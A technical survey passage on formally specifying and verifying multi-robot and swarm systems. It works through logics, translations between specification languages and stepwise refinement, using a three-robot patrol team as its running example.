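An agent's own rules can use scenarios as conditions, for example "if no other robot is charging, go and charge". Local rules and global patterns can therefore be written in the same vocabulary. The counting logics do not offer this, because their formulas describe runs rather than how an agent should act. Shen, Wang and Zhu (2004), in *Scenario Mechanism in Agent-Oriented Programming*, worked on bringing the idea into a programming language. A robot can follow such a rule only if it can observe the scenario, so the earlier question of what each robot knows also applies here.

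Engineers can reason about scenarios by proving that one includes another or leads to another. Suppose every robot's rules make it alternate between one step of patrolling and one step of charging. Then the scenario in which all robots patrol leads to the one in which all charge, which leads back to the first. This proves, without a simulation, that a synchronised team of any size leaves the site unpatrolled every second step. However, someone has to find the right scenarios. If a single robot starts out of step, neither of these two applies, and engineers need a new proof with different scenarios.

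### Distance, clusters and shape

Counting logics ignore how agents stand in relation to each other. "At least two robots are near the gate" is a count, because each robot is either near the gate or not. "Every patrolling robot has a colleague within 50 metres" concerns pairs of robots. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *STL-GO*, extend STL to such statements by means of graphs, in which the agents are nodes and the links between them carry numbers such as distances. The formula

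In φ, with links of weight W and a count in E

is true of an agent if the number of its incoming links that have a weight in the interval W and come from agents satisfying φ lies in the interval E. A second operator, Out, counts outgoing links. The requirement for the patrol team becomes

For every robot i: G(patrolᵢ ⇒ In patrol), with W = [0, 50] and E = [1, ∞]

An inner logic describes one agent and its neighbours, and an outer logic combines such statements about different agents. A single formula can refer to several graphs, such as one for radio contact and one for camera sight. Zhao and colleagues use this to require that, at all times, at least one other agent can sense a given agent or communicate with it, so that the team can tolerate losing one kind of link. They found no earlier spatio-temporal logic for reasoning about several graphs with one-way links in this way.

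The operator can also describe clusters. A formula can require every robot to have at least two others within 5 metres. No robot can then be isolated, but two groups of three robots at opposite ends of the site would satisfy the formula. Requiring a single connected group means following chains of links between robots. Nesting the operator covers a fixed number of links, while STREL, an older spatio-temporal logic, has a special operator for reaching one place from another. To describe shapes, the logic SpaTeL divides an area into quarters, divides each quarter into smaller quarters, and states conditions on the parts. It can express an even spread of robots as a similar density in all four quarters.

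To check a recorded run, a program starts with the smallest parts of the formula, computes at which times each is true of each agent, and works up to the whole formula. For the graph operators, it adds up the links that qualify at each time step. This takes much less computation than searching all possible runs, but the result applies only to the recorded run.

Zhao and colleagues also developed a monitor that each agent can run on its own with incomplete information. It returns true, false or undetermined. If the formula requires two suitable neighbours and an agent has only one neighbour, the agent can conclude that the formula is false without knowing anything about that neighbour. The monitor assumes that every agent knows the graphs, which is realistic if links change slowly but less so for robots that keep moving in and out of radio range. *Multi-Agent Planning with Spatio-Temporal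 and Topological Constraints using STL-GO* (2026) extends the use of the logic from monitoring to planning.

Messages create a further difficulty because they take time to travel. If the link from robot 1 to robot 2 is open at one step and the link from robot 2 to robot 3 is open at the next, a message from robot 1 can reach robot 3. If the links open in the opposite order, it cannot. *Monitoring Diameters of Causal Communication Graph with Spatio-Temporal Logic* (2026) argues that STREL, SpaTeL and a related logic cannot express the causal properties it needs, because their operators for time and space do not interact finely enough. It uses a different logic to monitor whether the agents' communication allows certain distributed protocols to run even if some agents fail maliciously.

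### Averages and probabilities

All these formulas are true or false of a single run, but some requirements concern a collection of runs or a long-run average. Sogokon and colleagues mention aviation, where standards often set an acceptable risk and fatality rates are measured per 100,000 flight hours, so no single flight can meet or break such a standard.

Probabilistic logics put a threshold on the probability of a run that satisfies a formula. For the patrol team,

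P≥0.99(G[0,1000] guarded)

means that with a probability of at least 99 per cent the site is never empty during the first 1,000 steps. A steady-state operator concerns the long run. S≥0.99(guarded) means that the site has a guard at least 99 per cent of the time once the effects of the starting state have faded.

The two can differ sharply. Suppose that at every step each of the three robots independently patrols with a probability of 80 per cent and otherwise charges. All three charge at once with a probability of 0.2³ = 0.008, so the site has a guard 99.2 per cent of the time and the steady-state requirement holds. But the probability that the site is never empty during 1,000 steps is 0.992¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000.

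Designers may also ask for a certain average number of robots on patrol. If n(t) robots patrol at step t, the demand that at least 80 per cent patrol on average is

lim (1/T) · (n(1) + … + n(T)) / 3 ≥ 0.8 as T → ∞

This is a different demand from "always at least one patrols", and a system can satisfy either without the other:

| Repeating states | Average on patrol | At least 80% on average | Always at least one |
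|---|---|---|---|
| CPP, PCP, PPC | 67% | fails | holds |
| PPP, PPP, PPP, PPP, CCC | 80% | holds | fails |
| CPP, PCP, PPC, PPP, PPP | 80% | holds | holds |

In the last two rows, every robot patrols for four steps and charges for one, and only the alignment of their schedules differs. The alignment does not affect the team's average, which is the mean of the three robots' individual averages, so an engineer can guarantee that average by checking each robot separately. "Always at least one" depends on what the robots do at the same moment, so individual averages of 80 per cent do not determine whether it holds.

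The requirement that the average exceed 80 per cent is also a liveness property, since after any finite beginning the robots can still meet it by patrolling for ever. It therefore cannot guarantee Φ, however high the threshold. Even an average of 99.9 per cent allows the site to be empty at one step in a thousand.

To compute such probabilities and averages exactly, a program typically solves equations with one unknown for each state of the composed system. Three robots with two states each give eight unknowns, and thirty such robots give more than a billion. Simulating many runs takes less computation but yields only estimates. Both approaches need realistic probabilities for the robots' behaviour, which someone has to measure or assume.

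### The group as an agent

Another approach gives the group its own specification, as if it were a single agent. In the design method of Fisher and colleagues, an agent consists of a specification, its content (the agents inside it) and its context (the agents it is inside). A patrol team is then an agent whose content is the three robots, and the team can belong to the content of a larger security service.

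Each agent has two further specifications, derived from the first. One describes the behaviour it offers to its context, and the other describes the constraints it places on its content. The patrol team could offer G guarded to the security service and impose the charging timetable on the robots. The security service would not need to know how many robots there are or when they charge. The timetable belongs to no single robot, so it provides the meso-level specification that the patrol example lacked.

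Fisher and colleagues require three proofs. The first is that the agent's own specification, the constraints from its context and the behaviour offered by its content can all be satisfied together. The second is that these three together imply what the agent offers to the outside. The third is that the agent's own specification and the constraints from its context imply the constraints it places on its content. The requirements apply at every level, so an engineer can verify a large organisation one group at a time.

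Agents also communicate through their context, which forwards each message to the other agents inside. The context can guarantee send ⇒ F receive, meaning that a sent message eventually arrives. This is enough for a robot that waits for another robot's promise before leaving to charge, because a slow message only delays its charging. A robot that relies on being warned when another leaves needs a stronger guarantee, because the warning may arrive too late.

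An agent can belong to several groups. If the patrol team requires robot 1 to stay and a cleaning team requires it to leave, no behaviour satisfies both. Fisher and colleagues reduce the risk of contradictions by restricting the offered and imposed specifications to simple if–then rules (Horn clauses). This restriction also limits what a group can require.

*Swarm-STL* (2025) treats groups as units in motion planning and uses temporal formulas that describe whole swarms. It divides a swarm's plan into time segments. "Always between times a and b" then requires the inner formula to hold in every segment that overlaps the relevant interval.

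### Where global requirements come from

Researchers have used formal logic to specify swarm properties since at least 2005, when Winfield, Michael Fisher and others did so in *On Formal Specification of Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems*. They believed this was the first such use. Engineers must still decide which properties to require, so *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, which grew out of a 2021 workshop of British researchers, includes among its challenges how to specify swarm-level properties in a way that helps people develop, verify and monitor the swarm. Abeywickrama and colleagues deliberately left out formal notation there until researchers better understood what a trustworthy system requires.

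*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposes a process for finding such requirements and collecting evidence that a swarm meets them. The process adapts guidance on machine learning and treats emergence, rather than learning, as the main source of complexity. Its six stages cover the scope of the safety case, the safety requirements, the data, the design of the emergent behaviour, its verification and its deployment. Each stage produces a written argument that links a safety claim to its evidence, and these arguments form the safety case.

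Their case study is a public cloakroom in which robots collect, store and return jackets. In the first stage, they identify hazards to the whole system, such as robots blocking an important path, and trace how one robot's failure can spread through its neighbours to the swarm. In the second, they turn these hazards into measurable requirements for performance, adaptability, human safety and the environment. For the first three, they consider operation without faults, operation with faults, and the worst acceptable case.

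Many of the resulting requirements translate readily into the notation of the counting logics, with STL's time intervals where needed. N is the number of robots:

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10% of the robots are stationary outside the delivery site at any time | G ¬[stationary, N/10] |
| Every robot outside the delivery site moves at least every 100 seconds | [G(outside ⇒ F[0,100] move), N] |
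| Fewer than five robots request help from trained staff at the same time | G ¬[request, 5] |
| Every robot within 3 metres of an attendee travels at less than 0.25 metres per second | [G(near ⇒ slow), N] |

The first and third requirements limit the swarm as a whole, while the second and fourth apply to each robot separately, so a developer can test those two on one robot at a time. The translation also shows that in a swarm of ten robots or fewer, "fewer than 10 per cent" means none, so a single stationary robot breaks the requirement. The study counts a robot as "stationary" if it stops for more than ten seconds.

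Other requirements fit less well. One limits the swarm to coming within 2 metres of a human fewer than ten times in 1,000 seconds, counting all robots together. This adds up events over time, whereas [φ, m] counts robots at one moment. Another requires that high-impact collisions over a day increase by less than 0.1 per cent when a tenth of the robots lose all communication. This compares two collections of runs, one with the fault and one without, so no single run can satisfy or violate it. It would also be very hard to test, because the swarm must have fewer than one such collision a day when there are no faults, and a 0.1 per cent increase on one a day would be one extra collision in 1,000 days.

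The thresholds reflect the hazards, the available measurements and what is realistic for the robots. The last consideration is risky, because the robots may be able to meet a limit that the public should not accept. An expert in safety-critical systems reviewed the requirements, and the team checked them all in a 3D simulation, except the requirement that people carry devices that report their location to the robots. The simulation reproduced a 4 by 4 metre laboratory, but the case study covers events with 50 to 10,000 attendees, so the requirements still need testing among crowds of that size.

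## Joining specifications written in different languages

Engineers often specify different parts of a robotic system in different languages. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) lists the formal methods researchers have used, case by case. Researchers chose a logic that can handle differential equations for the navigation of a ground vehicle, which moves continuously. They used LTL and an agent programming language for the decisions of a pilotless aircraft, and probabilistic state machines for a swarm of foraging robots. The patrol team has all these aspects, since a battery drains continuously, a robot decides when to leave based on its beliefs, and an operator may want to know only how many robots are on patrol.

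### Reading both specifications over the same runs

Joining two specifications with "and" means intersecting two sets of runs, so both must describe the same kind of run. Suppose S₁ applies to curves over continuous time and requires that robot 1's battery never fall below 10 per cent, while S₂ is Φ, which applies to sequences of states such as CPP, PCP, PPC. No curve is a sequence of states, so the intersection is empty even if the robots behave correctly.

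The remedy is to choose a set R of more detailed runs, with a map h₁ that extracts a battery curve from each run and a map h₂ that extracts a sequence of states. The joint specification is then

{r ∈ R : h₁(r) satisfies S₁ and h₂(r) satisfies S₂}

For the patrol team, a run in R could record every robot's activity and battery level at every instant. The map h₁ keeps robot 1's battery level, and h₂ samples the activities once a second.

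A badly chosen map can hide a failure. Suppose robot 1 is the only one patrolling and leaves for its charger at 3.2 seconds, and robot 2 starts patrolling at 3.6 seconds. The samples at 3 and 4 seconds are PCC and CPC, so the sampled sequence satisfies Φ even though the site was unguarded for 0.4 seconds. The engineer could let the robots switch only at whole seconds, or make h₂ record a new state at every switch.

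Probabilistic specifications need a different shared semantics because they describe a distribution over runs. One can also read an LTL formula this way, as the claim that it holds with probability 1, but this reading is slightly weaker than requiring it to hold on every run. For example, a robot that tosses a fair coin at every step to decide whether to charge satisfies GF charge with probability 1, even though a run in which it never charges is possible.

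### A common set of variables

In *Unifying Theories of Programming* (1998), Tony Hoare and He Jifeng express both specifications and programs as predicates, which are statements about observable variables. A plain variable stands for a value before a step, and a dashed one for the value after it. If p₁ means that robot 1 is patrolling and b₁ is its battery level, then p₁′ = ¬p₁ means that the robot alternates between patrolling and not patrolling, and p₁ ⇒ b₁′ = b₁ − 1 means that a step of patrolling uses one unit of charge. Both predicates use p₁ in the same sense, so "and" joins them directly.

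Each language becomes a "theory" with its own variables, operators and healthiness conditions, which exclude predicates that no real program could match. A theory of communicating processes, for example, has a variable tr for the events so far. One of its conditions is that tr must be a beginning of tr′, its later value, because a process cannot undo events that have already happened.

A pair of translations, called a Galois connection, can link theories with different variables. Take a theory that names the patrol robots and one that has only their number on patrol, n. Let L(P) be the strongest statement about n that follows from a statement P about named robots, and let R(Q) express a statement Q about n in terms of the robots. Then

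L(P) ⇒ Q if and only if P ⇒ R(Q)

so an engineer can prove a claim about the count in whichever theory is easier. Translating there and back loses information, however. "Robot 1 leaves and the others carry on" becomes "n falls by one", which also covers robot 2 leaving. As in the restricted counting logic cLTL, the local specifications disappear altogether, since the timetable CPP, PCP, PPC and a run that stays in CPP for ever both have the counts 2, 2, 2 and so on.

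### Translations that preserve truth

Joseph Goguen and Rod Burstall took a different approach, which leaves each logic its own notation. Their 1992 paper on institutions defines what a logic has to provide before anyone can translate to or from it. An institution consists of signatures (vocabularies), the sentences that one can write with each signature, the models that give the vocabulary a meaning, and a relation that determines which models satisfy which sentences. A change of vocabulary σ translates sentences from a signature Σ into a signature Σ′, and it turns models of Σ′ back into models of Σ. The satisfaction condition requires truth to survive:

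M′ satisfies σ(φ) if and only if M′|σ satisfies φ

Here M′ is a model of Σ′, and M′|σ is what remains of it when one looks only at the vocabulary of Σ.

In the patrol example, let Σ contain the words "patrol" and "charge" for a single robot, and let Σ′ contain patrol₁, charge₁ and so on for all three robots. If σ maps the single robot's words to those of robot 1, it translates GF charge into GF charge₁. For a run M′ of the team, M′|σ is the run of robot 1 alone. If M′ follows the timetable CPP, PCP, PPC, then M′|σ is C, P, P. GF charge₁ is true of M′, and GF charge is true of M′|σ.

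The condition can fail if, for example, robot 1's log records only changes of activity, so that P, P, C becomes P, C. X charge is then true at the start of the log, but X charge₁ is false at the start of the team's run. Formulas without X would keep their truth values under this translation, because their truth doesn't depend on how many times a state repeats in a row.

Researchers extended the idea to translations between logics, which must meet a similar condition. Till Mossakowski, Christian Maeder and Klaus Lüttich presented the Heterogeneous Tool Set (Hets) in 2007, which works with a graph of logics and the translations between them. A user writes each part of a specification in a suitable logic, and Hets translates the resulting proof obligations into a logic that has a theorem prover. The result depends on the translations being correct. Logicians normally prove each translation correct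 on paper, with a single proof that covers all sentences, before anyone adds it to the tool.

### From "at least one" to "at least 80 per cent"

Some requirements have no translation into a given logic. First-order logic, which adds "for all" (∀) and "there is" (∃) to the usual connectives, can express the condition inside Φ as ∃r patrol(r), whatever the number of robots. A tool without quantifiers needs a list of names instead:

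patrol₁ ∨ patrol₂ ∨ patrol₃

The translation preserves the formula's truth value when there are exactly three robots. If the operator adds a fourth and only that one is patrolling, the original formula is true but the translated one is false.

Suppose that at least 80 per cent of the robots must be patrolling at any moment. For a fixed number of robots, one can list every group that is large enough, as in the earlier translation from counting logic into LTL. A team of three needs all its members, and a team of five needs any four. As in that translation, the list grows rapidly for large teams.

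No first-order formula that uses only patrol(r) and equality can replace these lists for every team size. A formula with quantifiers nested k deep can refer to at most k robots at a time. Any such selection from a team of 4k patrolling and k charging robots has a match in a team with one more charging robot, and vice versa, so the formula has the same truth value for both teams. But exactly 80 per cent of the robots patrol in the smaller team, and fewer than 80 per cent in the larger.

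Arithmetic solves the problem. If |A| is the number of members of a set A, the requirement is

5 · |{r : patrol(r)}| ≥ 4 · |Robot|

for teams of every size. But a tool that cannot count still needs the long list, and somebody has to fix the number of robots before writing it.

### Agents in different programming languages

The robots in a team may come from different makers and run programs in different agent languages. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) is a model checker meant to handle such teams. Bordini, Dennis and colleagues built it on Java PathFinder, which explores all possible executions of a Java program, and describe it in *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs*. Developers write an interpreter for each language using a Java toolkit, which provides structures that many agent languages share, such as beliefs, goals, intentions and plans. All the agents then run inside one Java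 program, so AJPF can check every specification against the same runs.

AJPF's specification language combines LTL operators, except X, with five basic statements: that an agent believes something, has it as a goal, intends it or has just done it, and that something is observably true in the environment. The engineer should write Φ using the statement about the environment, requiring at least one robot to be observably on patrol at every moment. A formula about the robots' beliefs would count a stuck robot as a guard if it believed it was patrolling. The engineer cannot translate the earlier rule that robot 1 leaves only if it believes that a teammate intends to be patrolling in the next state, because AJPF allows neither X nor an intention inside a belief.

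By default, an agent believes a statement if it is among the agent's stored beliefs. Developers who connect a language without the toolkit can write their own test for belief. The same formula could therefore mean different things for two robots on the same team, and the developers have to justify each definition.

AJPF checks the specification only when an agent has completed a round of its reasoning. With this and other optimisations, AJPF visited 11 states in 4 seconds in an example with one agent that picks up a block, while plain Java PathFinder visited 11,080 in about 7 minutes. However, AJPF misses any violation that begins and ends within a single round.

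Bordini and colleagues showed in earlier work how to translate a team whose agents are written in several languages. However, all the experiments in this paper use one prototype language, with at most three agents sharing out tasks, so they do not test the checker on a team that mixes languages.

### One tool for each part

Engineers can also leave the languages separate and verify each part of a system with the tool that suits it. *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues, 2020) does this for a simulation of NASA's Mars rover with an added decision-making agent. The rover visits a set of waypoints, skipping any with high radiation, and should not open its arm or mast in strong wind.

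| Part | Tool | What the tool checked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's choice of waypoint | AJPF | After setting off for a waypoint, the rover eventually believes that it is there |
| Agent's response to its surroundings | Dafny, a language with built-in program proofs | The rover does nothing until its wheels, arm and mast are ready, and is never at waypoint B when radiation there is too high |
| Messages to the wheels, arm and mast | FDR4, a model checker for communicating processes | A command starts on the right device and eventually produces a result |
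| Running simulation | ROSMonitoring, which checks messages as they pass | Wind and radiation readings fit the assumptions of the Dafny model |

The results do not yet support a statement about the mission. AJPF verifies that the rover will believe it has arrived, but none of these checks shows that the belief is true. Cardoso and colleagues left the task of linking the results for future work.

Much the same group was developing a way to link such specifications in companion papers. Farrell, Cardoso and colleagues (2019), in *Modular Verification of Autonomous Space Robotics*, proposed using first-order logic to state an assumption about each component's input and a guarantee about its output. Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems*, applied this to a rover in which one component detects obstacles, a planner computes routes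 and an agent picks the shortest route. Each component's guarantee must imply the next component's assumption, which is a simple case of the contract reasoning in a later section. It follows that if the camera input is valid, the agent eventually picks the shortest obstacle-free route.

Cardoso and colleagues verified the rover's planner by proof in the modelling language Event-B and its agent in the agent language Gwendolen. They chose testing for the detector because it may contain a learned component. The conclusion about the whole rover is therefore no more certain than the tests of the detector. They recommend using several methods on each component where possible, since a formal proof usually concerns a simplified model, whereas tests can run the actual code.

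### What the translations changed

Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2022), in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, applied the method to a simulated rover that inspects 12 waypoints in a nuclear waste store. They reviewed the code that estimates the rover's position, tested its navigation in simulation, checked its agent with AJPF and proved by hand that its sensor software classifies radiation correctly. Their case study shows how much a requirement can change when it is translated from one language to another.

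The navigation contract uses exact coordinates, but a physical robot never stops at an exact point, so Luckcuck and colleagues tested whether it stopped within 25 centimetres of its destination. The mean error over 47 trips was 21.4 centimetres, and they concluded that the component met its contract. But the worst error was 43 centimetres, well outside the tolerance. They also report a standard deviation of only 4 millimetres, which cannot be right, because the best and worst trips alone (8 and 43 centimetres) imply a standard deviation of more than 3 centimetres.

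A first-order guarantee requires the rover to inspect any uninspected waypoint that it reaches. For the agent, the researchers had to replace this guarantee with 12 LTL formulas, one for each waypoint. Translated literally, each waypoint's formula required the rover to eventually perform the action "inspect" after reaching that waypoint. But in the agent's program this action does not name a waypoint, so the rover could reach waypoint 4 without inspecting it and still satisfy the formula by inspecting waypoint 5. The researchers noticed this and also verified a version based on the agent's belief about which waypoints it had inspected, which they considered closer to the intention although further from the wording.

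Another guarantee has three conflicting versions. In English, the rover must return to the exit if radiation is dangerous or no waypoints remain. The first-order formula does not connect the number of the last waypoint with the rover's position. It requires the rover to return if there is any number i for which waypoint i + 1 does not exist. Since i = 12 is always such a number, the formula literally requires the rover to return at all times. The LTL formulas follow the English version. The runtime monitor, which a program generated from the contract, omits the condition about remaining waypoints. Anyone who had translated the first-order formula faithfully for AJPF would have had to reject a correct agent.

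The people who do the verification are responsible for such mappings. Luckcuck and colleagues state that the link between their contracts and the tools is not formal, and that users must make sure each tool's version captures the contract. With institutions, one proof covers every sentence of a logic, but here an engineer has to justify each formula separately, preferably with a run that should violate it, such as one in which the rover skips waypoint 4.

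The choice of tool can also force a change of model. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) describes an inspection rover that has to recharge. Its engineers formalised 28 requirements and verified them with a model checker and a theorem prover. According to Luckcuck and colleagues, the model checker could not verify the planner on grids larger than 4 × 4. The theorem prover covered grids of any size, but only for a more abstract planner.

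The engineers stated in advance that the rover must never run out of battery, then showed that the components' contracts implied this. Luckcuck and colleagues instead combined similar contracts to see what followed, and derived only that the rover recharges fully when required. They value this approach because it may reveal emergent properties that nobody had thought to specify. For the patrol team, however, an engineer who wants to guarantee Φ has to specify it first.

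Luckcuck and colleagues also assessed 56 earlier verification papers to see where their method would apply. They judged 20 of the systems suitable. Another 20 were unsuitable because they were distributed systems or swarms with an unspecified number of similar members. Teams of fixed size, like the three patrol robots, were borderline. The method could probably cover them if it treated each robot as a component with parts of its own.

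## Refining a global specification down to the agents

Refinement turns a specification into a design in steps. At each step, the engineer proves that the more concrete version does nothing observable that the more abstract version could not do. For the patrol team, the engineer could begin with a description that leaves open how the robots coordinate and end with a program for each robot. If every step has a proof, a property of the first description also holds for the finished programs.

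### Matching concrete runs to abstract ones

Suppose the abstract description of the patrol team has one variable, n, the number of robots on patrol, which starts at 3. One action lowers n by one if n is greater than 1, and another raises it by one if n is less than 3. Since n never reaches zero, every abstract run satisfies Φ. The concrete description records each robot separately, in states such as CPP.

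A retrieve relation determines which abstract and concrete states correspond. Here it links 3 to PPP, 2 to CPP, PCP and PPC, and 1 to PCC, CPC and CCP. The concrete run PPP, CPP, PPP, PCP matches the abstract run 3, 2, 3, 2. No abstract state is linked to CCC, so the run PPP, CCC has no match. The run PPP, PCC also has no match, even though a guard remains at the site, because n cannot fall by two in one step.

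Concrete systems also take steps that an outside observer would not notice, such as sending a message. Li and Smith call these stuttering transitions and call the observable ones change transitions. Deleting the stuttering from a run leaves its observable trace. If tr(A) and tr(C) are the observable traces of an abstract system A and a concrete system C, then C refines A when

for every t in tr(C), there is an s in tr(A) of the same length such that sᵢ corresponds to tᵢ at every position i

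C can have fewer traces than A; for example, the robots might never let n fall to 1. But every trace of C must have a counterpart in A, so a property of all of A's traces also holds for all of C's. This works for formulas without the operator X, such as Φ. Both descriptions must also share a notion of a run, as they must when engineers combine specifications written in different languages.

### The objection that emergent properties do not refine

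Polack and Stepney (2005) argue in *Emergent Properties Do Not Refine* that this kind of development does not work for emergent systems. They start from a requirement for gliders, the small travelling patterns in the Game of Life. A glider must pass across a region, and two gliders that meet must produce a single glider that continues in the direction of one of them. The program that should meet this requirement consists only of cells, which change state but never move.

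Classical refinement pairs each abstract operation with a concrete one. The requirement has an operation that moves a glider, but the cells have only their update rule. The smallest box containing the glider shifts by one cell during the first update and by one cell at right angles to that during the third. It stays in place during the second and fourth, so the diagonal motion exists only over the whole cycle. An engineer could not fix this by giving the cells an operation that moves gliders, because the motion is supposed to emerge from the update rule. Polack and Stepney conclude that the abstract operations of an emergent system have no concrete counterparts.

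They find a similar problem with the starting state. Classical developments usually start with empty sets and zeros, but a grid with every cell off stays that way. To be sure of a glider, the engineer must "rig" the start by setting the cells exactly to one of the glider's four phases, with enough empty space ahead. Neither the requirement nor the update rule provides a way to find this pattern. The engineer must also add a monitor that recognises gliders over several updates, because a single snapshot cannot show motion.

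The argument is most convincing against refinement that pairs operations one to one. If one abstract move may correspond to four updates, three of which count as stuttering, a lone glider on an endless empty grid can be refined. The retrieve relation links each phase of the pattern, at each place on the grid, to a position of the glider, and the proof is a calculation of four updates. But only an engineer who already knows the pattern can write this relation. The requirement about collisions is also harder to meet, because the outcome in the Game of Life depends on the gliders' exact timing and alignment, and some collisions destroy both gliders.

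A year later, Stepney and colleagues stated the objection more cautiously, writing that classical refinement fails if the concepts of the two descriptions are "sufficiently distinct". One of their own examples of emergence is the Mondex electronic purse, a system in which purses exchange messages and each adjusts its own balance. They consider the transfer of money, viewed as a single indivisible event, to be weakly emergent. Engineers had proved this protocol correct by refinement.

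For systems with a wider gap, they considered retrenchment, which relaxes the conditions of refinement, but doubted it would be enough because it still needs two comparable languages. Instead, they translated the design itself. *Rule Migration*, by Turner, Stepney and Polack, turns a model with moving processes into a cellular automaton, a grid of cells with only local rules. The worked example is a simple two-dimensional random walk.

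### Development in smaller steps

In *Formal Development of Self-organising Systems*, Smith and Sanders (2009) argue that top-down development works satisfactorily for properties that emerge at the system level. Their case study uses agents that adapt and reach a given configuration on their own. Li and Smith formalised the approach in *A Formal Development Approach for Self-Organising Systems*. The engineer first describes the whole system as a single action that produces the desired state, then divides that action into smaller ones until they represent interactions between agents.

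No single proof then has to connect the group's goal directly to the agents' programs. Polack and Stepney also recommend intermediate descriptions, such as a glider on a grid and a cell on the same grid. The two sides disagree more about whether refinement can connect all the levels than about whether to add them.

Smith and Winter explain in *Incremental Development of Multi-Agent Systems in Object-Z* that standard refinement is too strict for this purpose. Object-Z is a specification language that describes a system by its variables and the operations that change them. Its usual form of refinement requires exactly one concrete operation for each abstract one, so an engineer cannot add messages between agents. It also forbids restricting when an operation can occur, so the engineer cannot make an agent more selective.

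In Smith and Winter's example, agents on a grid have their own tasks and may come across shared tasks that need several agents. The abstract version leaves open whether an agent takes charge of a shared task. In the refined version, an agent does so only if it expects at least as much reward per unit of time as from its own task. Smith and Winter therefore use action refinement, which lets engineers add actions and restrict existing ones, as long as the new actions do not change the observable state and the restrictions do not halt the system.

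MAZE, Li and Smith's extension of Object-Z, organises the refinement into macro, meso and micro levels. The macro level is often a single action that reaches the goal. Interactions at the meso level can still read and change the state of the whole system. At the micro level, each agent has its own variables and communicates through messages, which wait in a buffer and may arrive in any order. A condition called "progress" makes an agent wait until certain messages have arrived. It replaces the time limits that a physical system would need.

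### Four conditions for a correct step

Comparing complete traces is impractical, so Li and Smith use four conditions that an engineer can check on states and actions. Together, the conditions imply refinement, although they are slightly stricter than necessary.

- **Initialisation:** every concrete starting state corresponds to an abstract starting state. This rules out a design that begins in a situation the specification excludes.
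- **Action simulation:** every concrete change transition matches an abstract one, and every stuttering transition leaves the abstract state as it was. This rules out observable behaviour that the specification does not allow.
- **Termination:** the concrete system can stop only where the abstract one stops. This rules out new deadlocks, such as two agents that each wait for the other.
- **Convergence:** the concrete system can stutter for ever only where the abstract one can. This rules out agents that exchange messages endlessly and never act.

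The other two conditions are needed because a system that did nothing could satisfy the conditions on initialisation and action simulation. To prove convergence, one usually looks for a quantity that decreases, as in a liveness proof.

### Robots that assemble themselves

Li and Smith tried the method on the swarm described earlier, whose robots form a shape by following a gradient. The algorithm is modified from Støy and Nagpal's. At the macro level, a single action, Configure, moves the robots from wherever they are into the target shape. The first refinement replaces it with Place, which fixes one robot at a time in a target position. Because the observer looks at the robots' positions only after the shape is complete, every Place except the last is a stuttering step. Each of these steps reduces the number of target positions still to fill, which proves convergence.

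At the meso level, Place becomes two actions. In Recruit, a robot in the shape advertises a vacant position beside it, and in Move, another robot fills a vacant position. In their earlier paper, Li and Smith noticed that this pair achieves the effect of Place only if no other action comes between them. Robots could keep recruiting forever without any robot moving. Allowing only one Recruit before each Move would have prevented this, but Li and Smith wanted several robots to recruit at once, so they let each robot recruit only once.

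Checking for deadlock then exposed a more serious omission. If no robot is in the shape at the start, none can recruit, and the system stops before building anything. Li and Smith therefore required at least one robot to start in the shape, which is the role of the seed robot in Støy and Nagpal's algorithm. They could instead have let robots outside the shape recruit, but this was not the design they had in mind.

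The next version adds the gradient. The termination proof failed because a robot following the gradient may find no free position to move into. Støy had run into the same problem, and Li and Smith adopted his solution of restricting the shape to a porous scaffold, in which every position has a vacant one next to it.

Further problems appeared at the micro level, where a robot may receive a gradient value from a robot that is no longer its neighbour. The meso-level action passes values only between neighbours. To make action simulation hold, Li and Smith had each robot wait for the messages about its gradient before it asks where to move. They also found a deadlock in which a robot learns where to go but finds no free position there, so they added an action that cancels the move.

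These proofs are in prose, and the convergence proof for the gradient misses a case. When a recruiter has no vacancies left, it deletes its gradient value of 0. Any other robot deletes its value if no neighbour holds a value exactly one lower. Li and Smith calculate an upper limit on the number of such updates. But suppose robots A, B, C and D form a square and only A touches the recruiter, so that they hold the values 1, 2, 3 and 2. The following can then happen:

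1. The recruiter, A and B delete their values in turn.
2. C, which still has D's 2 beside it, passes a 4 to B.
3. D deletes its value, and B passes a 5 to A.
4. C deletes its value, and A passes a 6 to D.

The values can keep climbing around the square forever. Every update is stuttering, so the design violates the convergence condition. A new recruiter might interrupt the process, but the specification does not force it to do so in time. Network engineers call a similar fault in routing protocols "counting to infinity". The count would stop if robots ignored any value equal to or greater than the number of robots in the swarm. They would lose no useful information, because no genuine distance is that large. Li and Smith planned to translate MAZE into Event-B, a related language, to use its proof software.

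### The patrol robots with a token

A macro level with a single action that reaches a goal would be dangerous for the patrol team. The goal could be that all three batteries are full, checked only at the end. A design in which all three robots leave together would then pass, because CCC would occur during an unobserved step. Li and Smith acknowledge that such specifications do not always reflect ongoing behaviour. The counter n from the beginning of this section is a better macro level, because it is observable at every moment and the abstract system never stops.

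At the meso level, the three robots take turns, and a global variable records whose turn it is. Only that robot may leave to charge, and when it returns, the turn passes to the next. At the micro level, no robot can read a global variable, so a message called the token replaces it. A robot that receives the token goes to charge, returns, and then sends the token to the next robot. Leaving and returning change n, but sending and receiving the token are stuttering steps, which leave it unchanged.

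Each of the four conditions would catch a different mistake in this design:

| Condition | Mistake | Why the proof fails |
|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | All robots start at their chargers | No abstract state corresponds to CCC |
| Action simulation | A robot passes on the token as it leaves | The others can leave too, which would lower n from 1 to 0 |
| Termination | No robot has the token at the start | The team is stuck in PPP, although the abstract n can fall to 2 |
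| Convergence | A robot may pass on the token without charging | The token can circulate for ever while n stays at 3 |

To prove the correct version, the engineer needs the invariant that there is exactly one token and any charging robot holds it. When a robot leaves, the other two must therefore be on patrol, and n falls from 3 to 2. Once the robot is back, only two stuttering transitions, sending and receiving, can occur before the next robot leaves, so the design also converges.

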